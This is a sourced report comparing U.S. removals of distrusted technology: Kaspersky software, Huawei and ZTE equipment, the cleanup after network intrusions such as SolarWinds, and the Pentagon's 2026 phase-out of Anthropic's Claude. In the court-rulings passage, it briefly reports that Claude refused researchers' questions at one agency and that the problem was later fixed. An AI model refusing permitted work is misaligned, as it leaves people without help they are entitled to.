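The Air Force and the Army set out to replace planning and intelligence software because it was aging or hard to use. Governments have also ordered the removal of working products because officials distrusted the supplier, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two earlier U.S. orders of this kind went very differently. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company, and nearly all of them had searched their networks for it within about two months. In 2020 Congress set up a program to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from small telephone and internet networks, but more than half of the projects it covered were still unfinished in June 2026.

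### The Kaspersky directive

Antivirus software reads nearly every file on a computer and can delete what it finds. Homeland Security argued that hackers could exploit this "broad access to files and elevated privileges," according to Federal News Network. C4ISRNET's *DHS gives agencies 90 days to purge all Kaspersky products* (2017) reported that Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, also cited ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence agencies. The department's statement, quoted in The Moscow Times (2017), warned that Russia might use the access with or without the company's cooperation, so by its argument Kaspersky could not remove the risk by behaving honestly.

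The department issued its directive on September 13, 2017. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, still publishes the text as *BOD 17-01*. Agencies had three deadlines:

- **Within 30 days**, they had to report which Kaspersky products they had found, how many computers were affected and how they had searched.
- **Within 60 days**, they had to submit a removal plan with a timeline, the costs, the security functions they would lose and any replacements.
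- **At 90 days**, they had to start carrying out the plan, then report progress every 30 days until the products were gone.

The order required agencies to begin removing the software within 90 days, by December 12, but gave no date for finishing. C4ISRNET incorrectly described it as an order to get the software off federal systems within 90 days.

Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, told a House panel on November 14 that 96 of 102 agencies had responded, according to Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017). The other six were "very small," according to Fortune (2017). The Register's *US Homeland Security says hardly any Kaspersky software left on federal networks* (2017) reported that about 15 percent of agencies had found the software, which is roughly 14 if the share refers to those that responded.

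Most of these agencies had received Kaspersky in a larger package of security services rather than choosing it, Nextgov's *Kaspersky Software Found at 15% of Federal Agencies* (2017) reported. Some had bought computers that came with it, but the vast majority of the agencies' computers did not have it, according to a trade report copied in MalwareTips' *DHS Official*. NASA found it on a small number of workstations and mobile devices. The 15 percent figure therefore makes the software sound more widespread than it was, although it also omits national security systems and some military and intelligence systems, which the directive did not cover.

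### Kaspersky code inside other companies' products

The directive listed ten Kaspersky products by name and explicitly excluded Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products. That code was much harder to find than a program bundled with a new computer, because it had no name or icon of its own.

Software companies often build products partly from components they license from others. Suppose a company sells an email filter that uses Kaspersky's scanning engine, the part that recognizes malicious files. An agency that searches its network for the ten names finds nothing and truthfully reports that it has no Kaspersky products, but the engine still reads every incoming message and may still download updates from Kaspersky. The agency can find the engine only by getting a list of components from the filter's maker or having a specialist take the program apart. It then has to wait for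 the maker to change engines or replace the whole filter.

In the invented payroll example, the forgotten link to the building passes was inside the department's own systems, where a determined employee could have found it, but a hidden component sits inside a product that the agency can't easily inspect or alter. Leaving such components out of the directive probably made its deadlines achievable, but as a result the agencies' reports could not show how much Kaspersky code remained.

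In 2024 the Department of Commerce barred Kaspersky from directly or indirectly providing antivirus and cybersecurity products in the United States. "Indirectly" should cover supply through other companies, but banning sales doesn't show where the code is already installed.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, has since taken up the same problem in hardware. It keeps a list of banned equipment, and in July 2026 it announced plans to extend the ban from finished products to all their parts, according to Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components*. The wider ban could be hard to enforce when parts are scarce. *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the FCC has already given router suppliers temporary exemptions from a ban on foreign-made routers, after trade groups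 said shortages were forcing suppliers to change approved designs.

### Paying rural carriers to replace Huawei and ZTE

In 2019 the FCC barred carriers from spending its subsidies on equipment from companies it considered a security threat. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, signed in March 2020, required the FCC to reimburse small carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of such equipment. The FCC then ordered carriers eligible for its subsidies to remove the equipment. People in the industry call the program "rip and replace."

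The cost estimate more than doubled in two years:

| Date | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | $1.84 billion | Costs that carriers reported, of which at least $1.62 billion seemed eligible |
| 2020 | $1.9 billion | Money Congress provided |
| February 2022 | $5.6 billion | Costs in carriers' applications, before review |
| July 2022 | $4.98 billion | Costs the FCC approved |

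Only 52 carriers filed figures for the first estimate of the cost of replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, according to TLP's *FCC Estimates $1.84 Billion Cost to Rip and Replace Huawei/ZTE Equipment* (2020). Nextgov's *FCC Estimates Replacing Chinese Telecom Equipment Will Cost at Least $1.6 Billion* (2020) warned that the total could rise because it relied on companies to volunteer that they had the equipment. In Benton Institute's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel's Update on the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2022), Jessica Rosenworcel, who then chaired the FCC, gave Congress three main reasons for the funding shortfall: Congress had let more companies apply, the first estimate had left out costs that the law covered, and prices had risen because of inflation, scarce supplies and the law's one-year deadline for finishing the work.

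The money Congress first provided did not cover the approved costs, so the FCC gave carriers with two million or fewer customers 39.5 percent of their approved amounts. Larger applicants had lower priority. The FCC at first turned down Level 3 Communications for lack of money, and the company received only about 30 percent of its approved costs even after Congress covered the shortfall.

The shortfall lasted almost two and a half years. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury, and the agency borrowed all of it in March 2025. It repaid the loan in 2026 from a radio license auction that raised $3.57 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026).

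### How many projects were finished by 2026

With full funding in place, most carriers had until May 8, 2026 to finish. By June 15, carriers had certified that 53 of the 126 main applications, or 42 percent, were complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). One company could file many applications, so there were fewer carriers than applications. Viaero Wireless, which serves rural Colorado, had 22.

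Progress was probably also slower than some coverage suggests. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compared the 53 with 13 the previous December, but the same outlet's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) described the 13 as participants that had started the formal closeout process. By June, 22 participants had started that process.

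On May 1, the FCC granted 26 companies more time and said it did not expect to grant further extensions. But it extended four more deadlines in September, one of them to March 2027, and *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported another 14 extensions on October 13. According to the FCC, Level 3, which received its first payment later than the other carriers, has until May 27, 2027, more than seven years after the law.

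However, the count of finished projects understates the progress on security. Advantage Cellular had removed all its banned equipment and was waiting for the last three pieces of replacement equipment, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). Nemont Telephone Cooperative had also finished removal but was still building its new network.

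Carriers must also dispose of the old equipment and prove that they did. A Utah broadband provider agreed to pay $11,000 after it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. In May the FCC proposed fining another company $14,000 for keeping inspectors out of two sites.

### Why antivirus software was easier to remove than radio equipment

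An agency can download a different antivirus program in minutes, but carriers needed antennas, routers, cables and steel towers, and their suppliers were often late. The delivery date for the three pieces Advantage was waiting for slipped from February 2026 to March, then April, then May 18. Viaero was competing with data centers for power equipment. It told the FCC that a crew could not start at a site until every part had arrived, so one missing part could delay work at several sites.

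Replacing a radio means sending a qualified crew up a tower, whereas an administrator can usually uninstall a program from thousands of computers over the network. Broadband and data center construction also needed skilled workers. According to the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026), Country Wireless had five towers left to finish in northern Wisconsin, where the tower owner admitted only crews it had certified. When the scheduled crew withdrew, the next one was not available until after the deadline. In Alaska, one company had to move materials by barge and then by helicopter to reach its sites.

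**Continuity of service.** A computer can keep working, at some risk, while its antivirus program is off, but a carrier that takes down its only transmitter cuts off its customers, so it has to plan each changeover around them. Gogo, which provides internet service to aircraft, could not run its old and new networks in parallel. It had to test the new software in flight, get FAA certification and update its customers' aircraft before switching the whole country over. Its supplier delivered the software many months late. Broadband Breakfast's *Telecommunications Providers Struggle to Meet May Rip-and-Replace Deadline* (2026) reports that a carriers' association warned in February 2026 that rural communities could lose service if the FCC enforced the May deadline.

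Homeland Security told agencies that removing Kaspersky might affect their budgets and left them to work out the costs with their finance officers. The agencies had few copies to remove, so the bills were probably small. Small carriers had to replace whole networks and could not cover the cost from their own budgets. The head of their association said in Fierce Network's *FCC can only fund 39.5% of Huawei rip and replace costs* (2022) that the FCC program's money fell far short of what they needed.

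The funding gap accounts for much of the delay before 2025 but little of it afterward, since more than half the applications were still unfinished a year after the carriers had full funding. In the latest round of reports, 35 percent of carriers had supply problems, about 15 percent were short of labor, another 15 percent had weather problems and 11 percent were waiting for permits or site access. The share with supply problems had doubled in six months, though some of that increase may come from other carriers finishing and no longer reporting. Carriers also had a reason to emphasize outside causes, because the FCC only grants extensions for delays that are not their fault. It refused an extension to a Texas school district that cited a global memory shortage without explaining how the shortage had delayed its work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension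 Requests* (2026).

### Britain's deadline of 2027

In July 2020 Britain ordered Huawei out of its 5G mobile networks by the end of 2027. U.S. sanctions had forced Huawei to use its own chips, and Britain's cyber security agency advised ministers that it could no longer guarantee that the risk would be contained. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Consults on Plans to Restrict Huawei’s Involvement in Telecoms Networks* sets out the rules the government then proposed. Carriers would immediately stop installing Huawei equipment in 5G networks. By July 2023 they would cut Huawei's share of their non-core fiber and 5G networks to 35 percent, and by the end of 2025 they would remove its equipment from the high-capacity links in and between core networks.

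The pandemic had already pushed the 2023 date back six months. Britain gave its carriers over seven years, while the U.S. program gave each carrier one year from its first payment. A longer period lets carriers replace some equipment as it wears out and spreads out the demand for parts and crews. It also leaves distrusted equipment in service longer, but the short American deadline hasn't prevented that.

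### The dispute over whether the risk justified the cost

Kaspersky repeatedly denied the allegations against it. Manfra told the House panel that the department did "not currently have conclusive evidence" of a breach through the company's software, according to a Reuters story copied by the blog intuitivefred888 (2017). The Register thought her testimony should reduce some of the alarm. The department was also preparing for a legal challenge, according to CyberScoop's *DHS prepares for possible legal action over Kaspersky directive*. However, the New York Times had reported that Israeli intelligence had found Russia using the software to search for classified U.S. material.

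The department argued that a hostile government could gain control of a program that reads every file, a concern that held even without evidence of a past breach. Agencies could also replace the software cheaply, so even a modest risk justified doing so. The company suffered most of the harm, through lost business and a damaged reputation.

Huawei is a harder case because removal was so expensive. Neenan reported that U.S. lawmakers feared spying because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Huawei and ZTE deny that their products pose this danger. Huawei replied to the British proposals that political pressure had already delayed 5G by several years, and that the new rules would raise prices for households over "unfounded security concerns." Huawei had an obvious interest in saying so, but its point about cost was sound, since the FCC approved nearly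 $5 billion for small American carriers alone.

The argument for removing the equipment is stronger than the argument for the one-year deadline. Stopping new purchases limits the risk at little cost, while rushing the replacement raised prices and still left many carriers years late. Congress also weakened its claim of urgency by not covering the funding shortfall until December 2024. FCC Chairwoman Rosenworcel had warned that the shortfall put national security, network reliability and small businesses at risk, according to Benton Institute's *FCC Chairwoman Updates Congress on Funding Shortfall for Removing Insecure Equipment*.

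## Clearing intruders from government networks

Unlike Kaspersky's software, which stayed where agencies had installed it, an intruder in a network can notice the search, hide, and return after the defenders think they have finished. U.S. officials have described three large removal efforts, against a worm in military networks in 2008, Russian access to federal agencies through SolarWinds software in 2020, and Chinese access to telephone companies, which came to light in 2024.

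### The agent.btz worm in military networks

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The drive carried agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another). It spread through classified and unclassified systems, starting from a network run by U.S. Central Command. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, gave the first official account in *Defending a New Domain* (2010), which blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Until the infection, he said in the Pentagon news article *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, officials had not thought anyone could penetrate their classified networks.

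The cleanup, called Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months of stop-and-go work, according to Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack*. The Defense Department banned flash drives in November 2008 and partly lifted the ban in early 2010, the Associated Press (2010) reported. Fourteen months from the start of the ban is January 2010, so the cleanup probably ended at about the time the department eased the ban.

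*The worst cyber attack in DoD history came from a USB drive*, a popular military history article from We Are The Mighty, gives a likely reason for the delay. It reports that staff collected thousands of infected drives from troops and that new infections did not slow until well into 2009. Any infected drive still in use could reinfect a cleaned computer, so the department had to deal with the drives as well as the computers.

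Some people who worked on the cleanup doubted that foreign spies were responsible and thought the worm fairly harmless. Even if they were right, the military needed more than a year to remove it from its own networks. The cleanup was difficult enough that it helped lead to the creation of U.S. Cyber Command.

### The SolarWinds order to disconnect

Many federal agencies used Orion, a program made by the Texas company SolarWinds, to monitor and manage the devices on their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company and hid a backdoor, a secret means of access, in genuine Orion updates that customers could download from late March to early June 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). SolarWinds estimated that the intruders exploited fewer than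 100 of those customers. An official at the National Security Council counted nine federal agencies among the victims.

A security firm made the breach public in December 2020. On Sunday, December 13, CISA issued an emergency directive, *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise*, ordering civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately. The agencies' chief information officers had until noon the next day to confirm compliance. By comparison, the Kaspersky order gave agencies 90 days to begin removal.

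Agencies with trained staff first had to copy the memory of the affected machines, because switching off a computer erases any evidence in its memory. CISA told the others to disconnect the machines at once. Disconnecting them also took away a tool agencies used to watch their networks, just as they began searching for intruders.

The directive at first told agencies to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised and, once they had removed the intruders' known accounts and footholds, to rebuild those machines from trusted sources. Because Orion monitored so much, that could have meant rebuilding most of a network. In January 2021 CISA replaced the blanket rule with one that depended on what each agency had found:

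| Category | What the agency had found | What it had to do with Orion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It had never run an affected version | Upgrade to the latest version if it wanted to keep using Orion |
| 2 | Infected software had contacted the intruders, but a forensic search found nothing further | Rebuild the Orion servers with a new operating system and reset every account Orion had used |
| 3 | There was evidence that the intruders had gone further | Keep the machines disconnected and consult CISA before rebuilding |

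Agencies in categories 2 and 3 also had to label and isolate backups of the infected versions, so that nobody would restore the backdoor by accident.

Rebuilding from a trusted source was complicated because the source was SolarWinds, the company the intruders had broken into. The National Security Agency examined the repaired version of Orion and confirmed that the malicious code was gone. But CISA warned that the intruders had had long access to the system SolarWinds used to build its software. This likely put them in a strong position to find other flaws in Orion, which would remain after the backdoor was removed. Any agency that resumed using Orion had to accept that risk.

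In April 2021, CISA gave agencies with evidence of further activity until July 16 to follow its instructions for removing the intruders. By August, four agencies reported that they had finished the preparations and had either completed the removal or planned to, with some departures from the instructions. Another four had needed only the preparatory phase. In January 2022, House Oversight Committee chair Carolyn Maloney called the length of the removal work troubling (House Oversight Committee Democrats, *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response*, 2022).

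### The steps of an eviction

Security staff call the forced removal of an intruder an eviction. In May 2021, CISA published *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* and told agencies to complete its steps in order.

Defenders first find the extent of the intrusion. They list every computer that shares passwords or a login system with the infected server, then trace each password to the systems it opened. If the Orion server held the password of an administrator who looked after 40 file servers, all 40 are suspect, and so are any other passwords stored on them. If an agency could not confirm that all the activity on its accounts was harmless, CISA told it to assume that the intruders had the highest level of access the Orion server held. Before moving on, defenders also close unneeded connections and start recording more of what happens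 on the network.

The agency then acts across its whole network at once. It disconnects the network from the internet for three to five days so that the intruders cannot watch the work or send new instructions. An agency certain it had identified every compromised machine and account could disconnect only those. All the other computers have to stay on to receive the changes, which CISA called especially tricky when many employees worked from home. CISA suggested confining their laptops to a small, separate part of the network until staff had checked them.

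With the network cut off, staff replace the credentials, starting with the master key that the login system uses to confirm every user's identity. They have to change it twice because the system still accepts the previous key after a single change, and the first change must reach the whole network before they make the second. They then reset the passwords of ordinary users, administrators, automated services and network equipment, and cancel any login device, such as a code generator, that they can't account for.

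Staff also wipe and rebuild every computer the intruders altered. If the intruders only read data on a machine and left no sign of a change, it may not need rebuilding. For routers and similar equipment, staff check the installed software against the manufacturer's digital fingerprint or reinstall a clean copy. They restart every server and workstation and confirm that each task is complete.

Senior leaders then receive a report on the work done, the work outstanding and the remaining risk, and decide whether to reconnect. Monitoring matters most in the hours, days and weeks that follow. CISA warned that these intruders had shown "extreme patience" and gave agencies another 60 days to learn what normal administrator activity looked like, so they could spot anything unusual.

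CISA told agency leaders in *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) that the intruders might be "deeply burrowed" in the networks and that fully evicting them would be costly and complex.

### Why partial removal can fail

In the earlier payroll example, an intruder has altered the department's payroll server, stolen an administrator's password and created a spare account in the building-pass system. Staff rebuild the server on Monday and plan to change the passwords on Friday. On Tuesday the intruder logs in with the stolen password and alters the server again. The department has paid for a rebuild that did not remove the intruder, who now knows that someone is looking. If staff change the passwords first but miss the spare account, the intruder can use that instead.

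The odds get worse as the number of footholds grows. Suppose defenders have a 90 percent chance of finding each one, and finding one doesn't help them find the next. The chance of finding all ten is:

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If an intruder has ten footholds in a network and defenders have an independent 90% chance of finding each one, they would miss at least one about two times in three. Defenders may do better in practice, because finding one foothold often leads them to another. But removing nine footholds out of ten can leave the intruder with nearly as much access as before.

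Intruders can keep access to a network after their original way in is closed. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that Chinese hackers were using flaws in its Exchange email software. They could leave a small program on an email server that let them back in even after its owner installed Microsoft's fix. CISA therefore required agencies to search their networks for signs of intrusion as well as fix or disconnect the servers. The SolarWinds intruders had entered some networks by other routes, so an agency that only removed Orion might have left them inside.

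Intruders can go on stealing data while defenders map the network, which is the argument against waiting for a complete plan. CISA compromised by ordering agencies to disconnect Orion at once and setting a deadline for the full eviction seven months later. This was sensible because the breach was already public, so disconnecting Orion did not alert the intruders. When intruders don't know they have been found, defenders have a better reason to finish the map first.

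### Salt Typhoon in the telephone networks

Civilian agencies had to follow CISA's SolarWinds orders, but CISA could only advise private telephone companies. U.S. officials say a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon targeted nine of them in 2024, including Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen. The group stole audio from intercepted calls and many call records, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. By August 2025 the FBI had counted at least 200 U.S. organizations as victims, along with companies in 80 other countries, according to Security.NL's *Senator VS*.

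The intruders altered some of the carriers' largest routers to keep their access, according to U.S. intelligence agencies. A carrier can't easily follow CISA's instruction to cut the network off for several days, because its customers' calls and internet traffic depend on those routers. It has to rebuild equipment while the rest of the network is running, which gives an intruder more chances to move elsewhere in the network.

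In December 2024 officials said they still did not know the full extent of the intrusions they had been investigating since late spring, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). That month the FBI and CISA advised carriers to log activity on their networks, list all their devices and change default passwords. Companies need to take these basic steps before they can start looking for an intruder.

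By May 2025, telecom industry representatives were saying they had cleared the intruders out. People familiar with the U.S. investigations were not convinced, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025). In CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*, a mid-2025 interview, Brett Leatherman of the FBI called the intruders "largely contained" and "dormant." He also said they were "locked into the location they're in," which implies they were still inside the networks.

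The FBI's position in February 2026 was more cautious than the carriers'. CyberScoop's *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are ‘still very much ongoing’* (2026) attributes that assessment to Michael Machtinger, a deputy assistant director. SC Media reported from the same talk that the FBI and CISA had helped to mitigate the intrusions successfully, but that the group kept targeting vulnerable older systems. Both can be true, since a carrier may have removed intruders who keep trying to return. Neither article reports that the FBI declared every carrier clear.

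Outsiders have little way to check companies' security claims. Senator Maria Cantwell asked AT&T and Verizon for the security reviews they had cited to support their claims. The companies refused and stopped Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that did the reviews, from releasing them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026). The risk of helping another attacker is a reason not to publish such reviews, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a Senate committee, which could read them in private.

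After the intrusions, the FCC legally required carriers to secure their networks, but it withdrew the rule in late 2025 in favor of voluntary agreements. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would also rely on voluntary practices, with an optional certification, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. A carrier could earn the certificate by following good practice and still have intruders in its network.

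### Why defenders cannot prove that an intruder is gone

Searching a network cannot prove that it is clean, because defenders may miss a computer, account or setting that still gives the intruder a way in. Scanning tools look mainly for traces that investigators already know about, and an intruder with a stolen password may leave none of these. CISA noted that such activity often looks like ordinary use of the network.

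Missing records make the problem worse. Of the 23 civilian agencies that reported to CISA about SolarWinds, 14 said they had seen no suspicious activity, and six said they lacked the data to tell what had happened on their networks. GAO's figures don't show how many agencies were in both groups, but for any that were, seeing no suspicious activity is weak evidence that there was none. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none.

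Even 180 days of logs was too little in this case. Logs going back 180 days from the directive of December 13, 2020, would begin on June 16. An agency that had installed an infected update in late March would have no record of the first eleven weeks or so, when the intruders might have created the accounts they used later.

Agencies therefore settle for weaker evidence. They confirm that they completed every step, scan for known traces, check software against the manufacturer's fingerprints and look for a period without suspicious activity. The fingerprint check is the strictest because it detects any change to a program, even one nobody has seen before. But it only works if the manufacturer's copy is clean. The infected SolarWinds updates were genuine releases, so they would have matched.

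A quiet period is weak evidence that a patient opponent has stopped. Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, built a new network of hacked routers and other devices while the FBI was dismantling its old one in late 2023. It used the new network for about three years, according to Lumen researchers cited in The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). Anyone watching only the old network could have concluded that the group had stopped.

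When CISA (2021) announced its eviction guidance, it said only that the guidance would help organizations "reduce the likelihood" that an intruder kept a foothold. GAO concluded that the eviction work had provided "a degree of confidence" that the SolarWinds intruders were gone, but that they might still have undiscovered access. Each agency's leaders had to decide how much of that risk to accept before reconnecting to the internet.

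## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

On February 27, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to phase out Anthropic's Claude within six months. Unlike the worm that the military had to remove in 2008, Claude had been installed deliberately, and many staff wanted to keep it. On October 5, 220 days after the order, the department said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Air Force has spent far longer trying to replace its planning software. But officials have released little evidence that the removal was complete, and people who worked with the system have given accounts that are hard to reconcile with the department's.

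### What the Pentagon had installed

U.S. intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the ban. From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. That July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

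Claude was the first large language model approved to run on classified military networks, according to a Reuters story carried by Air Force Times. It was still the only one running there in early March 2026, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

Much of the classified work went through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which organizes intelligence and helps choose targets. Analysts used Maven to find and sort satellite images and drone video, then passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to a BBC report published in Spanish by Prensa Libre. Officials also used it to prepare one-page reports for their superiors. Some U.S. allies also share intelligence through Maven.

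Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in certain tightly controlled places. She described it as closer to a chatbot than to an agent acting on its own, and said it was not connected to "effectors," the military's word for things that act on the world, such as weapons. If she is right, switching Claude off would slow analysts down but leave the maps, sensor data and weapons working.

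Claude's work still informed decisions about what to attack. A person familiar with its military uses told CBS News that it mainly sifted large numbers of intelligence reports, finding patterns and summarizing them. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in the war with Iran and striking most of them. He said a human was still involved, but that AI was doing work that used to take days. The thousand-a-day figure is an outside expert's estimate, and it doesn't separate Claude's contribution from other software's.

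Reuters reported that developers across the Pentagon also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software, and that some had created agents to search large amounts of data. Two people told Reuters that Maven itself used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code. The department therefore had to deal with what had been built with Claude as well as the model itself, and instructions written for Claude might not suit another AI.

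Anthropic supplied each model as a finished product to the department or one of its contractors. After that, the company could not see what the military typed into the model, change it or shut it down, and neither side disputed this in court. Updating the model meant replacing it entirely with a new version, which the department and the companies hosting it tested first. Kaspersky's antivirus software, by contrast, regularly downloaded updates from its maker, so the installed copy of Claude was easier to leave in place for a few months, even for officials who distrusted Anthropic.

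### The dispute over contract terms

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new platform for giving its staff AI tools. The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both were contractual limits that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

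Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal and that a supplier should not set further limits on military operations.

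Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, traced his concern to the January 2026 raid in which U.S. forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir afterward whether the military had used Claude in the raid. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company called the question routine, but that Michael took it as a sign that Claude might become unavailable in the middle of the next operation. The court record describes what appears to be the same incident, and adds that Amodei told the department before the ban that he did not object to that use.

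Michael has since described wider restrictions, saying in a CNBC interview on November 20 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He may have been thinking of earlier versions of the terms, since by early 2026 the two sides were arguing over only two limits.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had offered several times to help the military move to another supplier.

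### The split court rulings

The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and on March 9 the company challenged each designation in a separate court. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the February orders and one of the designations while the case went on, but left the department free to move to other AI suppliers by lawful means.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused a procurement law written to keep out adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could reach Claude through a back door after installation. By August it had dropped that claim and conceded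 that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose inner workings people cannot easily inspect.

Anthropic challenged the second designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 the court declined to suspend the designation because it was unwilling to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 a three-judge panel upheld the designation two to one.

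The majority read the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as requiring only that Hegseth's judgment be reasonable. An unreliable product could count as a risk even if its maker meant no harm, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

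Both rulings can stand because the two courts applied different laws. They disagreed more directly about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government had acted because of what Anthropic said in public, while the appeals panel concluded that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential.

The panel and Lin also viewed some of the same evidence differently. The panel relied partly on a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff were using the commercial version. Lin noted that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. The panel also gave weight to Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

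On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 18, the administration urged the judges to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch.

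A win for Anthropic would end the exclusion, but the department could still choose other suppliers. The uncertainty affected the removal mainly by giving staff and contractors a reason to wait.

### Memos and moving deadlines

On February 27, Hegseth gave the department until August 27 to remove Claude. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, a ban that officials later narrowed to work on defense contracts. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, then issued a memo with instructions for carrying out the announcement. Most accounts date the memo to March 6, but Lin's ruling dates it to March 5.

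Davies gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Officials were to start with systems that supported critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense, according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026). This doesn't prove that Claude was running in nuclear systems, because the memo covered every network the department had.

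Only Davies could grant an exemption. She would consider one only for critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no workable alternative. The office requesting the exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify by the 180-day deadline that they had complied.

On April 2 Davies issued a second memo that was almost word for word the same. It restarted the 180 days and left out the phrase calling Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk," according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Lin had blocked one of the designations a week earlier but had allowed the department to change suppliers, so the new wording was probably an attempt to comply with her order. The deadline moved as follows:

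| Date in 2026 | Event | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth order the phase-out | August 27 |
| March 6 | Davies sends her first memo | September 2 |
| April 2 | Davies sends her second memo | September 29 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own order | September 29 |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | September 1, for those contractors |
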